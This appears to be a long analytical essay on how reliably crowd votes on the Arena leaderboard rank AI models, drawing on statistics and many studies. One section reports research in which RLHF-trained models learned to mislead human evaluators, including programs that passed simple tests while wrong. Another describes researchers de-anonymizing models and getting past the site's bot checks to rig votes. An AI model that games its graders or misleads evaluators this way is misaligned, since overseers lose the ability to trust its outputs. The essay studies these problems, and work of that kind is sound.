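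Even a slight advantage over chance makes the majority of a large enough crowd almost certain to be right. If each voter is right 52% of the time, the probability that the majority is right is 66% with 101 voters, 90% with 1,001 and 99.997% with 10,001. With 10,001 voters, the share who are right has a standard deviation of half a percentage point, so the expected 52% is four standard deviations above an even split.

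The theorem also implies that if each voter is wrong more often than right, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong. If each voter is right 48% of the time, the majority of 10,001 voters has a 99.997% chance of being wrong.

In Arena, a voter is right when they vote for the stronger model, so the relevant probability is p in the formula above. If p is 54%, a large crowd will rank the two models correctly even though nearly all the voters are guessing. The reply therefore refutes any version of the critique that relies only on voters' ignorance. If p is 49.4% because style slightly favors the weaker model, 10,001 voters will rank the weaker model first about 88% of the time, and 100,001 voters will do so almost always.

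Surge AI, a company that sells expert ratings, claims that real voters are right less than half the time. It reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them, which would make voters right 48% of the time. Surge has an obvious interest in this result. A sample of 500 also has a margin of error of more than 4 percentage points, so the true figure could be above one half. And disagreement over single answers does not show which model the votes favour overall, because errors in opposite directions cancel out.

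Independence is the other condition. Arena's voters do not see one another's votes, but this does not guarantee independence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) warns that people who never influence each other can still make the same errors if they have the same evidence, concepts or habits of thought. Arena's voters would make the same errors if, for example, they shared the assumption that a long answer with headings is a careful one.

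Statisticians can restore independence by holding the common causes fixed, for example by looking only at votes between one plain-spoken model and one polished rival. Those votes may be close to independent. But the voters must now be right more than half the time on this particular pair, and they may not be, even if they are right more than half the time on average. The encyclopedia describes this as a fundamental tension, because the conditions that make independence plausible tend to make competence implausible.

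Suppose voters compare ten pairs of models. In nine pairs, they favour the stronger model 60% of the time. In the tenth, where the stronger model writes plainer answers, they favour it only 45% of the time. Voters are right 58.5% of the time on average, but with enough votes, the crowd will rank nine pairs correctly and the tenth incorrectly.

Agreement among the voters would not reveal the problem either. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) point out in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* that advisers with similar errors can be unanimously wrong more often than independent ones. They also cite experiments in which people often treated correlated opinions as independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), a study of AI models that grade other models, found that more accurate judges do not necessarily make more independent errors.

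Condorcet's theorem also requires that one of the choices be correct. This holds for the two proofs about prime numbers but may not hold for the two answers about Cornwallis. If there is no correct choice, a majority vote can show which emphasis people prefer, but it cannot be right or wrong.

### If users cannot tell the models apart

Another defence of the votes, which doesn't require voters to be right, is that two models are equally good for users who can't tell them apart. In the same discussion, a commenter called tbrownaw made the related point that Arena asks voters which answer best fits their needs, which may be entertainment or winning an argument instead of factual accuracy.

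Crowd votes are good enough for many decisions. Someone who wants a birthday poem or ideas for a weekend trip can judge the result by reading it, and loses nothing by ignoring differences that only an expert would notice. If two models are equally pleasant to use for these tasks, the cheaper one is the sensible choice. Opus 4.6 costs far less per task than Fable 5.1, so their tie in the votes is useful information for such users.

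A tie on the leaderboard does not show that users are indifferent. A 50% win rate could mean that nobody can tell the models apart, or that programmers strongly prefer one and novelists strongly prefer the other. In the second case, neither group should treat the models as interchangeable.

The defence fails when an error shows up only after the vote. In one of the votes that Surge AI reviewed, the winning answer claimed that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The round pan has a base of about 64 square inches and the rectangular one 117. A voter who followed this advice with a recipe for the larger pan would have nearly twice as much batter as fits, but would discover this only while baking, after the vote had been cast.

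Economists call products and services that buyers can't evaluate even after using them "credence goods." Much medical and legal advice falls into this category, and an AI model's answers can too. Suppose one model gets 1% of tax questions wrong and another gets 3% wrong, and the wrong answers look as convincing as the right ones. Users will vote for the two equally often, even though the first makes 10 mistakes per 1,000 questions and the second makes 30. Some users will never trace a penalty back to the answer that caused it.

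Goedecke uses the same difference between voting and working to explain why the models that win votes are not always the ones people rely on. A person who compares two answers only to judge them may prefer the padded one, but when debugging a program they end up using whichever model gets it working fastest. They can therefore be indifferent between two models on Arena and clearly prefer one after a week of work.

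Users' indifference between two models is also a poor guide for people who decide on behalf of others. A hospital choosing a model to summarize patient records has to care about omissions that a hurried doctor would not notice. A government agency cannot learn whether a new model can break into computer networks from whether users prefer its travel plans to the old model's.

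## Prompts that every leading model answers acceptably

The critics' argument starts with saturated prompts, meaning those that every model in the comparison answers acceptably. A request for the capital of France is saturated for any set of current chatbots, but a request for a proof that there are infinitely many primes is not saturated if any of the models gives a false proof. Saturation therefore depends on which models one compares. It also depends on the standard for an acceptable answer, since most home cooks would accept some recipes that a pastry chef would reject.

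Two acceptable answers can still differ in quality. Suppose two models both prove that there are infinitely many primes, but only one explains why the number constructed from a finite list of primes must have a prime factor missing from the list. A test marked right or wrong would give both full marks, but a mathematics teacher would prefer the fuller proof, and a voter might too. If the stronger model wrote it, the prompt still counts towards h in the win-rate formula, the share of prompts on which the stronger model's answer is better. A saturated prompt is useless for comparing quality only if the answers are equally good or the voter misses the difference. In principle, votes therefore have an advantage over fixed tests, because a vote has no maximum score.

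### What people type into Arena

*Who Defines "Best"?*, a study from Yonsei University, analyses the prompts behind 135,634 Arena votes on 53 models, cast between April and July 2025. A language model summarised the topic of each prompt, and the researchers grouped the summaries into 400 clusters and then into 53 categories. About 30% of the prompts concern programming or AI, close to the third that Arena assigns to software. The rest cover topics such as school science, fiction, shopping, cooking and legal questions.

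A prompt's topic is a poor guide to its difficulty, since a software prompt can be about a missing bracket or about a fault that appears once a month. For mathematics, though, the team kept 2,773 prompts with a definite solution and had two AI models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, grade both answers to each. On the 2,143 prompts where the two graders agreed, both answers were correct in 67%, exactly one was correct in 23%, and both were wrong in about 10%.

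About two thirds of these prompts were saturated for the two models paired on them. The figure may be too high for the models of 2025, because the 630 prompts on which the markers disagreed were probably harder than average. It is more likely too low for today's leading models, since the 2025 pairs included many weaker ones. Nobody has published a comparable figure for cooking or legal questions, where correctness is harder to mark.

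Voters can choose a tie when two answers are equally good, but they often pick a winner instead. They did so 56% of the time when both answers to a mathematical prompt were correct. On more than 1,000 prompts that contained only a greeting, such as "hi there", they picked a winner 79% of the time, compared with 72.5% on the average prompt. A low share of ties is therefore poor evidence that voters found a meaningful difference between the answers.

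*Who Defines "Best"?* treats the choices between greetings as arbitrary noise. Some probably are, but others may reflect a consistent preference for warm greetings, which would not average out over many votes. Greetings themselves hardly affect the ranking, because they make up less than 1% of the votes and Arena reduces the number of repeated prompts before it fits the ratings.

### How the order changes with the type of prompt

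The overall ranking depends on the mix of prompts, so the Yonsei team also ranked the models within each category and compared each category's ranking with the overall one. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was above 0.93 for home maintenance. It was lowest for data processing and analysis (0.60), web front-ends (0.70), and simple queries and quick facts (0.76).

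The result for quick facts fits the critics' account. If nearly all the models get a simple fact right, votes depend more on taste and luck, and the ranking can differ from the overall one. But small samples always produce some differences by chance. An average category has about 2,600 votes, or around 100 per model, which is far too few to rank similar models reliably.

Chance is much less likely to explain some of the individual results. MiniMax-M1, a Chinese model, came first in mathematics, with 138 wins and 30 losses, but 19th overall. None of the eight Claude models was in the overall top 20, yet three were in the top five for data processing. The team asked a language model to explain those wins, and it attributed them to correct and precise handling of structured data. That is only a model's guess at voters' reasons, but it would help answer Goedecke's question of why Claude models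 that people relied on for work did poorly on the leaderboard.

Voters' preferences among models also depend on the language of the prompt. In *Robust AI Evaluation Through Maximal Lotteries*, Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) divided Arena votes into four groups by prompt language. They looked for a mix of models that no single model would beat on average when a model was drawn at random from the mix for each comparison. On the pooled votes, the best mix was Gemini 2.5 Pro alone. The mix with the best result in its worst language group consisted of Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.

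On some prompts, voters disagree about what makes an answer acceptable. *Who Defines "Best"?* identified 1,158 prompts about political or historical disputes. Only 6% of the answers took a side, and these won 54% of the 81 decisive votes they were involved in, which is too close to half to show a general preference. One voter may find a neutral answer evasive while another finds any other answer biased, and a single rating combines both judgements.

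Recent models still rank differently from one category to another. Gemini 3 Pro is 14th in Arena's creative-writing category, 24th on the overall text board and 41st in software. Claude Fable 5.2 is first in creative writing, eighth overall and outside the top fifteen in software. For a user with one kind of task, the ranking for that task is therefore more useful than the overall ranking.

### How Arena selects hard prompts

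If easy prompts dilute the differences between models, one remedy is to rank the models on hard prompts, as Arena first did in May 2024. Li, Chiang and Dunlap (2024), in *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena*, used Meta's Llama-3-70B to check more than a million prompts against seven criteria: specificity, domain knowledge, complexity, problem-solving, creativity, technical accuracy and real-world application. A prompt's hardness score is the number of criteria it meets. For example, "Hello" scores 0 and "what is cake" scores 1. Prompts that scored 6 or 7, about 20% of the total, went into the new category. Users' votes still decided how the models ranked in that category.

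Selecting hard prompts changed the ranking. Llama-3-8B, a small model that had been level with the original GPT-4 on English prompts overall, fell well behind it on the hard ones.

However, the criteria describe what a prompt looks like, not whether models fail on it. One prompt that Li and colleagues give as an example of a score of 6 asks for the integral of e^(−x²) over the whole real line. The solution is a standard textbook trick that any leading model can now do, so the prompt is both "hard" and saturated. Conversely, users in the Yonsei data asked 205 times how many r's are in "strawberry", because this trivial question was known to trip up chatbots. A fixed score becomes outdated as models improve. The category had about 1.3 million votes by October 2025, according to Arena.

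Arena introduced a stricter filter in November 2025. LMArena's *Arena Expert and Occupational Categories* reports that roughly 5.5% of prompts qualify as "expert", about a quarter of the share that had qualified for Hard Prompts. The company argues that this subset separates models more sharply.

### Two models that expert prompts separate

LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* supports this claim with data from 1 December 2025. It compares the ratings of 139 models on general and expert prompts, after style control. Two of them were almost level on general prompts and far apart on expert ones:

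| | General prompts | Expert prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1,460 | 1,545 |
| Grok 4.1 | 1,465 | 1,440 |
| Expected win rate of Opus 4.5 | 49.3% | 64.7% |

The company calls the change in a model's rating between the two its "expert advantage", which is +85 for Opus 4.5 and −25 for Grok 4.1. Each number depends on how one aligns the two scales, since separate fits have separate zero points, but the 110-point difference between the models does not.

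Sampling error is also too small to explain the gap. A model with 20,000 votes overall would have about 1,100 on expert prompts. Judging by the margins Arena publishes for other models, its expert rating would be uncertain by about 20 points, and the difference between two such ratings would be uncertain by less than 30.

Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 are an extreme pair, though, because Opus 4.5 had the largest expert advantage of all 139 models, while Grok 4.1 lost points. The medians show a more typical effect of the filter. LMArena distinguishes 42 "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, from 97 that don't. The median expert advantage was +15 points for thinking models and −9 for the others, a difference of 24 points, or about 3 percentage points of win rate. Thinking was neither necessary nor sufficient for a gain, since the Opus 4.5 in the table is the non-thinking version,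 and o1-preview, an early thinking model from OpenAI, lost 11 points.

Expert prompts are so rare that even a large lead on them barely affects the overall rating. If Opus 4.5 wins 64.7% of the votes on the 5.5% of prompts that are expert and exactly half on the rest, its overall win rate is 50.8%, a lead of about 6 rating points. But it was 5 points behind Grok 4.1, so saturation alone does not quite explain the general ranking. For Grok 4.1 to be level or ahead, something on the ordinary prompts must have favoured it slightly, perhaps better answers, a more appealing style or luck.

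### Harder questions or better judges

The expert ranking has two possible advantages over the general one. Its prompts may be harder, so one answer is more often better than the other. Its voters may also know more, so they notice the difference more often. On Arena, the person who writes the prompt also casts the vote, so prompt difficulty and voter knowledge change together. LMArena credits the voters, saying that experts have higher standards.

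In the formula for the vote, a win rate of 64.7% with neutral style means that quality decides 29% of the votes. This could happen if Opus 4.5 gave the better answer to 59% of the prompts and voters noticed half the time, or if it gave the better answer to only 33% and voters noticed 90% of the time. A third possibility is that people who write expert prompts prefer the way Opus 4.5 writes. Style control removes the effect of length and formatting, but a preference for a dry tone or careful qualifications could remain.

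Voters who ask expert questions aren't necessarily experts either. People often ask because they don't know the answer, and a student can paste in a problem from a graduate exam. To tell whether the questions or the voters explain the result, researchers would have to show ordinary users the answers to expert prompts, and show experts the answers to ordinary prompts. If ordinary users also preferred Opus 4.5 on the expert prompts, the harder questions alone could explain the result. If experts also preferred it on ordinary prompts, their judgement or taste would be the better explanation.

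A wider spread also doesn't mean the order is more accurate. Ranking the models by answer length would spread them widely and give nearly the same order every time, but it would be a bad guide to capability. Checking the expert ranking requires results that don't depend on the votes.

The pattern across model families is mildly encouraging, because it is roughly what one would expect if expert votes tracked capability. OpenAI's GPT-5 models and its o3 and o4 reasoning models gained 14 to 35 points on expert prompts, while its older GPT-4 family lost 13 to 39. Google's Gemma models, which are small enough for people to run themselves, lost 33 to 70. It is less clear why Opus 4.5 gained 85 points without thinking and only about 52 with it, since extra reasoning usually helps on hard problems.

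Later general votes also moved towards the experts' view. On Arena's text board of 22 November 2026, Opus 4.5 ranks 54th and Grok 4.1 ranks 69th. In the software category, they rank 45th and 87th. The experts may have detected a real difference before the general ranking showed it. But Arena changed how it collects votes in the meantime, and Grok's original 5-point lead may have been due to chance.

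### Whether technical prompts still separate the leaders

Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 are now old models, and a filter that separated them in December 2025 may not separate their successors. The software category gives some idea of what has happened since, although it includes easy prompts as well as expert ones. The table compares the software category with creative writing and the overall text board, all from late 2026.

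| Category | 1st | 10th | 15th | Gap from 1st to 10th | Win rate of 1st against 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All text prompts | 1,527 | 1,501 | 1,493 | 26 points | 53.7% |
| Software | 1,549 | 1,531 | 1,527 | 18 points | 52.6% |
| Creative writing | 1,525 | 1,490 | 1,482 | 35 points | 55.0% |

The leaders are closer together on software than on text in general. Arena has only a third as many votes for software, and fewer votes normally make ratings scatter more, so the true gap between the leaders may be even smaller. The top two models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, are 1 point apart. The gap is widest in creative writing, where quality is largely a matter of taste, though some of the extra width may be noise because that category has fewer votes.

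The leaders' scores can thus be close together even when the prompts are technical. The most difficult 5.5% of prompts might still separate the leaders, with the difference hidden by routine questions about error messages. But these figures are evidence against the idea that voters will distinguish the best models as long as the prompts come from professional work. The leaders are much further apart on the web-development board, but users there can try out the finished application.

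### What correct solutions reveal

A task that every model solves may still reveal which model is more capable. A chess coach can watch two players win the same simple endgame and see that one understands it better. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), by researchers at LASR Labs, the UK's AI Security Institute and several other institutions, tests whether a similar comparison is possible for AI models.

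The team simulated saturation with past models, using tasks from science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity whose results are known. It grouped the models by the half-year of their release and used the models in one group as references to predict the capability of those in the next. A task counted as saturated if the three best reference models all solved it. For these tasks, the team collected the full transcripts of correct solutions, including the model's reasoning, messages and use of software tools. It left out incorrect attempts so that the predictions could draw only on how a model solved a task, not on whether it did.

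From these transcripts, the team tried to predict how well each new model would do on the remaining, harder tasks. It measured performance with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates test-takers' ability and the questions' difficulty together. In its simplest form, the formula is the same as Arena's, with a task in place of the opposing model. The main test covered 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026.

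The best method was pairwise judging, in which an AI judge compares two transcripts for evidence of capability. The method then uses the known abilities of the reference models to convert the judge's verdicts into a prediction. Its mean squared error was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that uses only the saturated scores and so gives every new model the average ability of the old ones. On the ability scale, the typical error fell from about 1.2 to 0.5.

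Part of that improvement comes from a weak baseline. New models tend to be better than old ones, so a forecaster who had read no transcripts could probably have beaten the baseline by adding a little to the old average. But other methods used the same transcripts and did much worse than the pairwise judges. Predicting from simple features such as length gave an error of 0.86, and having a judge score one transcript at a time gave 1.01. Neither was significantly better than the baseline across the four fields. The pairwise judges therefore picked up on more than length or surface style.

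The team then hid parts of the transcripts. Hiding the reasoning had these effects on the judges' error:

| Field | Complete transcript | Reasoning hidden | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.18 | 0.62 | 2.14 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.20 | 0.75 | 1.39 |
| Science | 0.27 | 0.94 | 0.65 |
| Mathematics | 0.31 | 0.51 | 1.32 |

The increase was statistically significant in every field except mathematics. The baseline figures come from the main test, where the errors for complete transcripts were slightly different, so the last column is only a rough comparison. Even so, judges did worse than the baseline in science when they couldn't see the reasoning, which makes up more than 90% of those transcripts. Hiding the models' messages instead made no significant difference in any field.

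A final answer may still reveal something. In coding, the judges also assessed six commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Fable 5, without access to their reasoning, and beat the baseline on all six. But they could still see the commands that the models ran and the output.

The method is also less reliable than the headline figure suggests. When each field was analyzed separately, pairwise judging was significantly better than the baseline only in coding and cybersecurity. The team tested mathematics and science separately for each half-year from early 2024 to early 2026, and pairwise judging failed to beat the baseline in four of these ten tests.

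The worst failure came in early 2025, when the first reasoning models arrived. In mathematics, the error was 0.24 for three new models without reasoning and 6.20 for five reasoning models. The judges placed the reasoning models 2.1 to 3.0 units too low on the ability scale. Hiding the reasoning text roughly halved the error, to 3.37, but that improvement could have been chance. None of the reference models were reasoning models, so they offered little guidance on how to read the new transcripts. A safety team relying on this method would have underestimated the new models just as mathematical ability jumped.

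The study shows that saturated tasks can contain information about capability, but it doesn't show that Arena voters can extract it. The judges were AI models that read long transcripts and looked for signs of ability. Voters see mainly the final answers and choose the one they prefer. If two models both solve the integral of e^(−x²), one may have recalled the polar-coordinate trick at once while the other found it after three false starts. The judges could read the false starts, but a voter may see only two finished derivations of √π.

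## What voters can and cannot judge

When one model answers a prompt better than the other, the vote helps that model only if the voter notices. In the win-rate formula, c is the chance that the voter notices, and the critics claim that it is low for the leading models. It probably varies a lot between tasks, because people miss quality differences for different reasons. They may not know enough to see the difference, checking may take more time than they are willing to spend, or the difference may have no visible effect until long after the vote.

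### Knowledge, time and delay

Suppose a parent asks two models how much paracetamol syrup to give a child who weighs 12 kilograms, from a bottle with 250 milligrams in every 5 millilitres. A standard dose is 15 milligrams per kilogram, which makes 180 milligrams, or 3.6 millilitres. One model gives this answer. The other gives 7.5 millilitres, which would be right for the weaker syrup sold for small children but is about twice the standard dose here. A pharmacist would see the mistake within seconds, but the parent can't tell which figure is right, even after looking at them for longer.

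Even voters who are able to judge an answer may not take the time to do it. A mathematician who asks for a proof might get two six-page proofs, one of which swaps the order of two limits on page four without justification. She knows enough to find the gap, but reading both proofs properly would take an afternoon, and few voters would spend that long.

Comparing final answers is quicker than checking each step, but it can miss errors in the reasoning. For *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), three frontier models wrote numbered solutions to physics questions, and physicists with relevant expertise assessed 174 of the 237 solutions. Some solutions reached the correct final answer through a faulty step. Identifying that step consistently is also hard. When two assessments of the same solution both identified a first faulty step, the steps matched only 51.4% of the time, compared with 15.1%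 for random picks.

The third case is a shop owner who asks for a database design. Both models propose tables for products, customers and orders. One design stores the price the customer paid with each order, while the other looks up the product's current price. Both work on the day of the vote, but when the owner first raises a price, the second design changes the totals on old invoices that include that product. An experienced developer would foresee this, so an expert voter can sometimes judge a design without waiting to see how it performs. But even an expert may be unable to pick the better of two sound designs if the choice depends on whether the shop later sells abroad.

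The obstacles overlap, since a parent who has the leaflet needs only a few minutes to check the dose. But the remedies differ. More time would be enough for the mathematician, while the shop owner would have to vote again a year later.

### Whether judging is easier than producing

People are often good judges of things they could not make themselves. Someone who has never written a joke can tell whether one is funny, and a manager who can't program can see that a booking page works. If judging is generally easier than producing, voters could keep ranking models correctly long after the models have surpassed them.

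For some tasks, an answer is clearly much easier to check than to work out. The false proof about primes failed because 30,031 is 59 × 509. Finding those factors by hand can take 17 divisions, one for each prime up to 59, but checking them takes one multiplication. The claim that 2,311 is prime also concerns factors, but a reader checking it by hand has no such shortcut and has to try all 15 primes up to 47.

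One failing input proves that a program is wrong, but a program that works on a hundred inputs may still fail on the next. The manager can confirm that the booking page accepts a booking, but she will not know whether it refuses two bookings for the same room unless she thinks to try it.

Voters can check an answer to the extent that they can test its important qualities before voting. They can judge a joke as soon as they read it. They can also check most of a small website, which fits the wide gaps on Arena's web-development board, although clicking through a site does not reveal whether it stores passwords safely. They need an outside source to check the dose of syrup.

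Seeing two answers side by side also helps. If they give doses that differ by a factor of two, the parent knows that at least one is wrong, even if neither would look suspicious alone. Votes on closely related models suggest that people notice small differences. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.8 million Arena votes and found that votes between versions of one model were 1.37 times as decisive as the ratings predict. The figure was 1.12 for two models from the same laboratory. The paper attributes this to near-copies agreeing on most points, so that voters compare them on the few details that differ. But those details may be matters of style rather than quality, and a comparison does not reveal a mistake that both answers contain.

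### People who checked answers and were paid to be right

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct test of whether people can tell right answers from wrong ones. It also tests whether a common training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), makes this harder. In RLHF, developers train a model to produce answers that people rate highly, usually with an automatic scorer that imitates their ratings.

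For a reading task, the team hired 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. Each saw a long passage, a question with two possible answers, the answer a model chose, and the model's argument for it. They had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. For a programming task, ten computer science and electronic engineering students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own tests. Evaluators earned more money for correct verdicts. The team used 250 questions per task and did not tell the evaluators whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

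The reading model's training had two versions, one using a scorer built from Arena votes and the other using a scorer built from people's judgements of similar arguments. The programming model was rewarded for passing the two simplest available tests, because students in a pilot study had mostly written a few simple tests.

| Task and training signal | Wrong verdicts, before and after RLHF | Wrong answers approved, before and after RLHF |
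|---|---|---|
| Reading, Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The training barely changed how often the models were right, but evaluators approved of their answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often. After the second version of the reading training, evaluators judged the model's answers less accurately than chance.

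The programming result suggests that competent people can't always tell whether a program works. Before RLHF, wrong programs typically failed the first test a student wrote. Afterwards, some wrong programs passed all three to five tests a student tried. They were also harder to read, so students had to rely more on testing. Students spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so laziness doesn't explain the result.

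Students also tended to make the same mistakes. Two students' verdicts on a program correlated at 0.63, but a student's verdict correlated at only 0.49 with whether the program was correct. If their errors had been independent, the correlation between two students' verdicts would have been 0.49 × 0.49, or 0.24. Adding more students would therefore have helped much less than if they had erred independently, as Condorcet's theorem assumes.

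The experiment is a limited guide to Arena today. Both models had about 7 billion parameters and were far weaker than current ones. Evaluators judged one answer at a time, which may be harder than comparing two. The reading task mainly measured how well evaluators judged when short of time. The passages had about 5,000 tokens, or nearly 4,000 words, which take most people about 15 minutes to read. People without a time limit produced the answer key, so the questions were not beyond human ability.

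Wen and colleagues also trained models on actual correctness. Those models got better at the tasks, and their wrong answers misled evaluators far less often. This suggests that training for approval, more than greater ability, makes errors hard to see. Laboratories that train on votes like Arena's may therefore lower c for later voters.

### Confidence and citations as substitutes for checking

People who can't check an answer can still judge how sure it sounds. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, using hidden instructions to make the writing either authoritative or cautious. Paid crowdworkers then marked factual errors, and the researchers checked 300 examples themselves to estimate the true error rate.

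Crowdworkers found fewer of the errors than the researchers did, and they missed more of them in the assertive texts. They reported more factual errors in the cautious texts than in texts written without special instructions, while the researchers found fewer. The researchers admit that they were not strictly unbiased judges, and the models date from 2023, but slightly stricter marking would not easily explain why the two groups' results differed in opposite directions.

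In a separate test, Hosking and colleagues asked some crowdworkers to list the errors in 900 texts and others to rate the texts' overall quality. Refusing to answer lowered the rating most, and factual errors lowered it much less. A bad overall impression also affected judgements of fact. When the researchers paired a prompt with an answer to a different prompt, crowdworkers marked the answer as less factual, although the mismatch did not make its statements false.

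Recognisable names can have a similar effect. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), an analysis of how people evaluated AI answers, describes evaluators who trusted an answer because it mentioned the right countries or institutions, even when it connected them incorrectly.

Citations should make checking easier, since they show the voter where to look. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected about 12,000 votes between March and May 2025 on models that search the web. For roughly 800 conversations, an AI system opened the cited pages and labelled each citation as supporting the claim, irrelevant to it or contradicting it. The team then added the number of citations of each kind to the Bradley–Terry model. A positive coefficient means that answers with more citations of that kind tend to win.

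Voters favored answers with more supporting citations (coefficient 0.29), and they favored answers with more irrelevant citations almost as strongly (0.27). Contradicting citations had no significant effect, so there was no sign that voters penalized them. These are correlations, and answers with many irrelevant links may have been better in other ways. But the simplest explanation is that most voters saw the links and didn't open them.

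Some voters consider whether citations support an answer. On *SciArena* (2025), a platform where researchers compare answers about scientific literature, supporting citations helped an answer and irrelevant ones hurt it. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that people preferred more varied citations but fewer in total, and penalised answers whose citations didn't match their own reference lists. Voters can see such a mismatch in the answer itself, but to judge whether a source supports a claim, they have to open it or already know what it contains, as researchers in the field often do.

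Miroyan and colleagues also compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without web search on the ordinary text board, hiding the citation links. Over 544 votes, users had no significant preference overall, but on requests to look up a fact they significantly preferred the version with search. They may have recognised better facts, or they may have liked the dates, names and statistics that searching adds. If they liked the added details, invented ones would also have helped an answer win.

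### Arena's own fact-check

Arena accepts that votes are a poor measure of accuracy. On 14 July 2026, it added an optional ranking that combines votes with an automatic fact-check. The fact-check samples random comparisons from the site, extracts the claims that can be checked on the web, and has AI search agents estimate the probability that each claim is true. The answer with the higher average probability wins the factual comparison, and a larger difference counts as a stronger win. If only one answer makes such claims, it ties if they are true overall and loses if they are false.

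By then Arena had checked more than 2 million claims from about 170,000 comparisons. In ordinary chat, answers averaged five claims each, and 87% of the claims were true. If errors were independent, about half of five-claim answers would contain at least one false claim. The real share is probably lower, because errors tend to cluster in the same answers. A voter checking both answers would have to look up about ten claims, which would take ten minutes at a minute each.

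Arena found only a weak positive correlation between models' vote ratings and their factual ratings. Anthropic's models were generally more popular, while OpenAI's newest models were generally more factual. This may help explain why OpenAI has no model in the top fifteen on the November text leaderboard, although the fact-check predates some of the models now at the top. Over the past year, vote ratings rose for nearly every company's models, but only OpenAI's factual rating improved steadily. Google's most factual models were still those in the Gemini 2.5 series.

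Most of the top models by votes also lose points as factual accuracy is given more weight. This would happen with any second measure that correlates only weakly with votes, just as a school's best sprinters would drop in the rankings if half the marks came from spelling. The lost points are therefore little evidence of anything beyond the weak correlation between votes and accuracy.

The correlation also doesn't prove that voters fail to notice errors. They may notice a small mistake and still prefer the answer because it solves their problem. An answer with nine true claims and one false one loses the factual comparison to an answer with one true claim and no false ones, even if the first is far more useful. Arena calls its own check "very pedantic" in *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) and gives this as the reason facts get a weight of only 25%. The AI checkers can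 be wrong too.

The fact-check shows that a high vote rating is weak evidence of accuracy. To measure how often voters notice errors, Arena would have to count how often the more accurate answer won when the difference in accuracy was clear. It has the data for this but did not give that number when it launched the ranking.

### Careless votes and honest mistakes

Some bad votes come from people who could have judged correctly but didn't try. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2025) calls these votes apathetic. It distinguishes them from adversarial votes, cast to promote a particular model, and arbitrary votes, cast by sincere voters who have no clear reason to prefer either answer.

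One study simulated apathetic voting by replacing a share of the votes in a public set of about 55,000 Arena votes with random ones, treating the original votes as correct. With 10% random votes, one of the three test models rose five places, one fell five, and the third did not move. Noise would be expected to move models in both directions. All three models ranked well below the top and together appeared in less than 10% of the data, so the result provides little evidence about how random votes would affect a leader with 80,000 votes.

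Adversarial votes all push in one direction, and deliberately giving 10% of the votes to a test model raised each of the three models tested by at least four places. To do this, an attacker must be able to recognise the model behind an anonymous answer. Zhao and colleagues built a detector that identified at least 91% of the target model's answers and correctly ruled out 87% to 90% of the others. In October 2024 they also got a program past Arena's bot checks and cast 100 votes on the live site, all ties to avoid distorting the ranking.

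To study arbitrary votes, Zhao and colleagues gave four computer science students clear guidelines and unlimited time to rate answers to broad questions, such as how to improve the education system, on qualities like reasoning and organisation. The students' agreement never rose above 0.27 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and it was sometimes below zero. More effort or expertise would not have fixed this, because the questions have no agreed best answer. Zhao and colleagues argue that such votes are still useful, since an even split correctly shows that two models are about equally good at answering broad questions. The votes become a problem when there are so many that they obscure the results from prompts on which the models differ.

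Nobody knows how many of Arena's votes are careless, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. One sign of carelessness is the bias Arena found in its converted chats towards the left-hand answer, since position does not affect quality. *RSI Arena* (2026) gives a rough idea of the scale from a small event, a four-day voting platform run at a language-model conference in San Francisco and online. Of the platform's 1,685 ordinary votes, 394 (23%) failed the organisers' checks, chiefly a test of whether the voter had had time to read both answers. Yet voters passed 100 of 102 attention checks, in which one answer was off-topic. Voters can evidently spot an off-topic answer by skimming, without reading closely enough to find a mistake in a relevant one.

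A platform can counter inattention by paying for correct verdicts, requiring a reason for each vote or discarding votes cast too fast. These measures help much less when voters lack the knowledge to judge. The evaluators in the RLHF experiment earned more for being right and used nearly all the time they were given, but still approved almost half of the wrong programs. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers passed more than 97% of their attention checks and still trusted confident texts too much.

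The cause of a single bad vote is rarely clear. In one comparison that Surge AI reviewed, the voter preferred an answer that put a line from *The Wizard of Oz* in the wrong scene over one that correctly had Dorothy say it when she arrives in Oz. The voter could have checked with a search, but may have been careless or had no reason to suspect a mistake. Tamara Broderick, one of the researchers who changed Arena's leader by deleting two votes, told MIT News in February 2026 that many of the most influential votes looked like user error. In some of them, the user had chosen the clearly worse answer.

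Random votes only narrow the gap between two models, but if voters share a tendency to trust confident answers, they can put the worse model ahead.

### How well voters judge different tasks

A few studies have compared people's choices with an outside standard. In the smallest, *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), people who had the relevant source material in front of them judged 96 pairs of conversations. They called 39 pairs equal. In 41 of the other 57, they preferred the conversation that an automatic scorer had rated as more correct.

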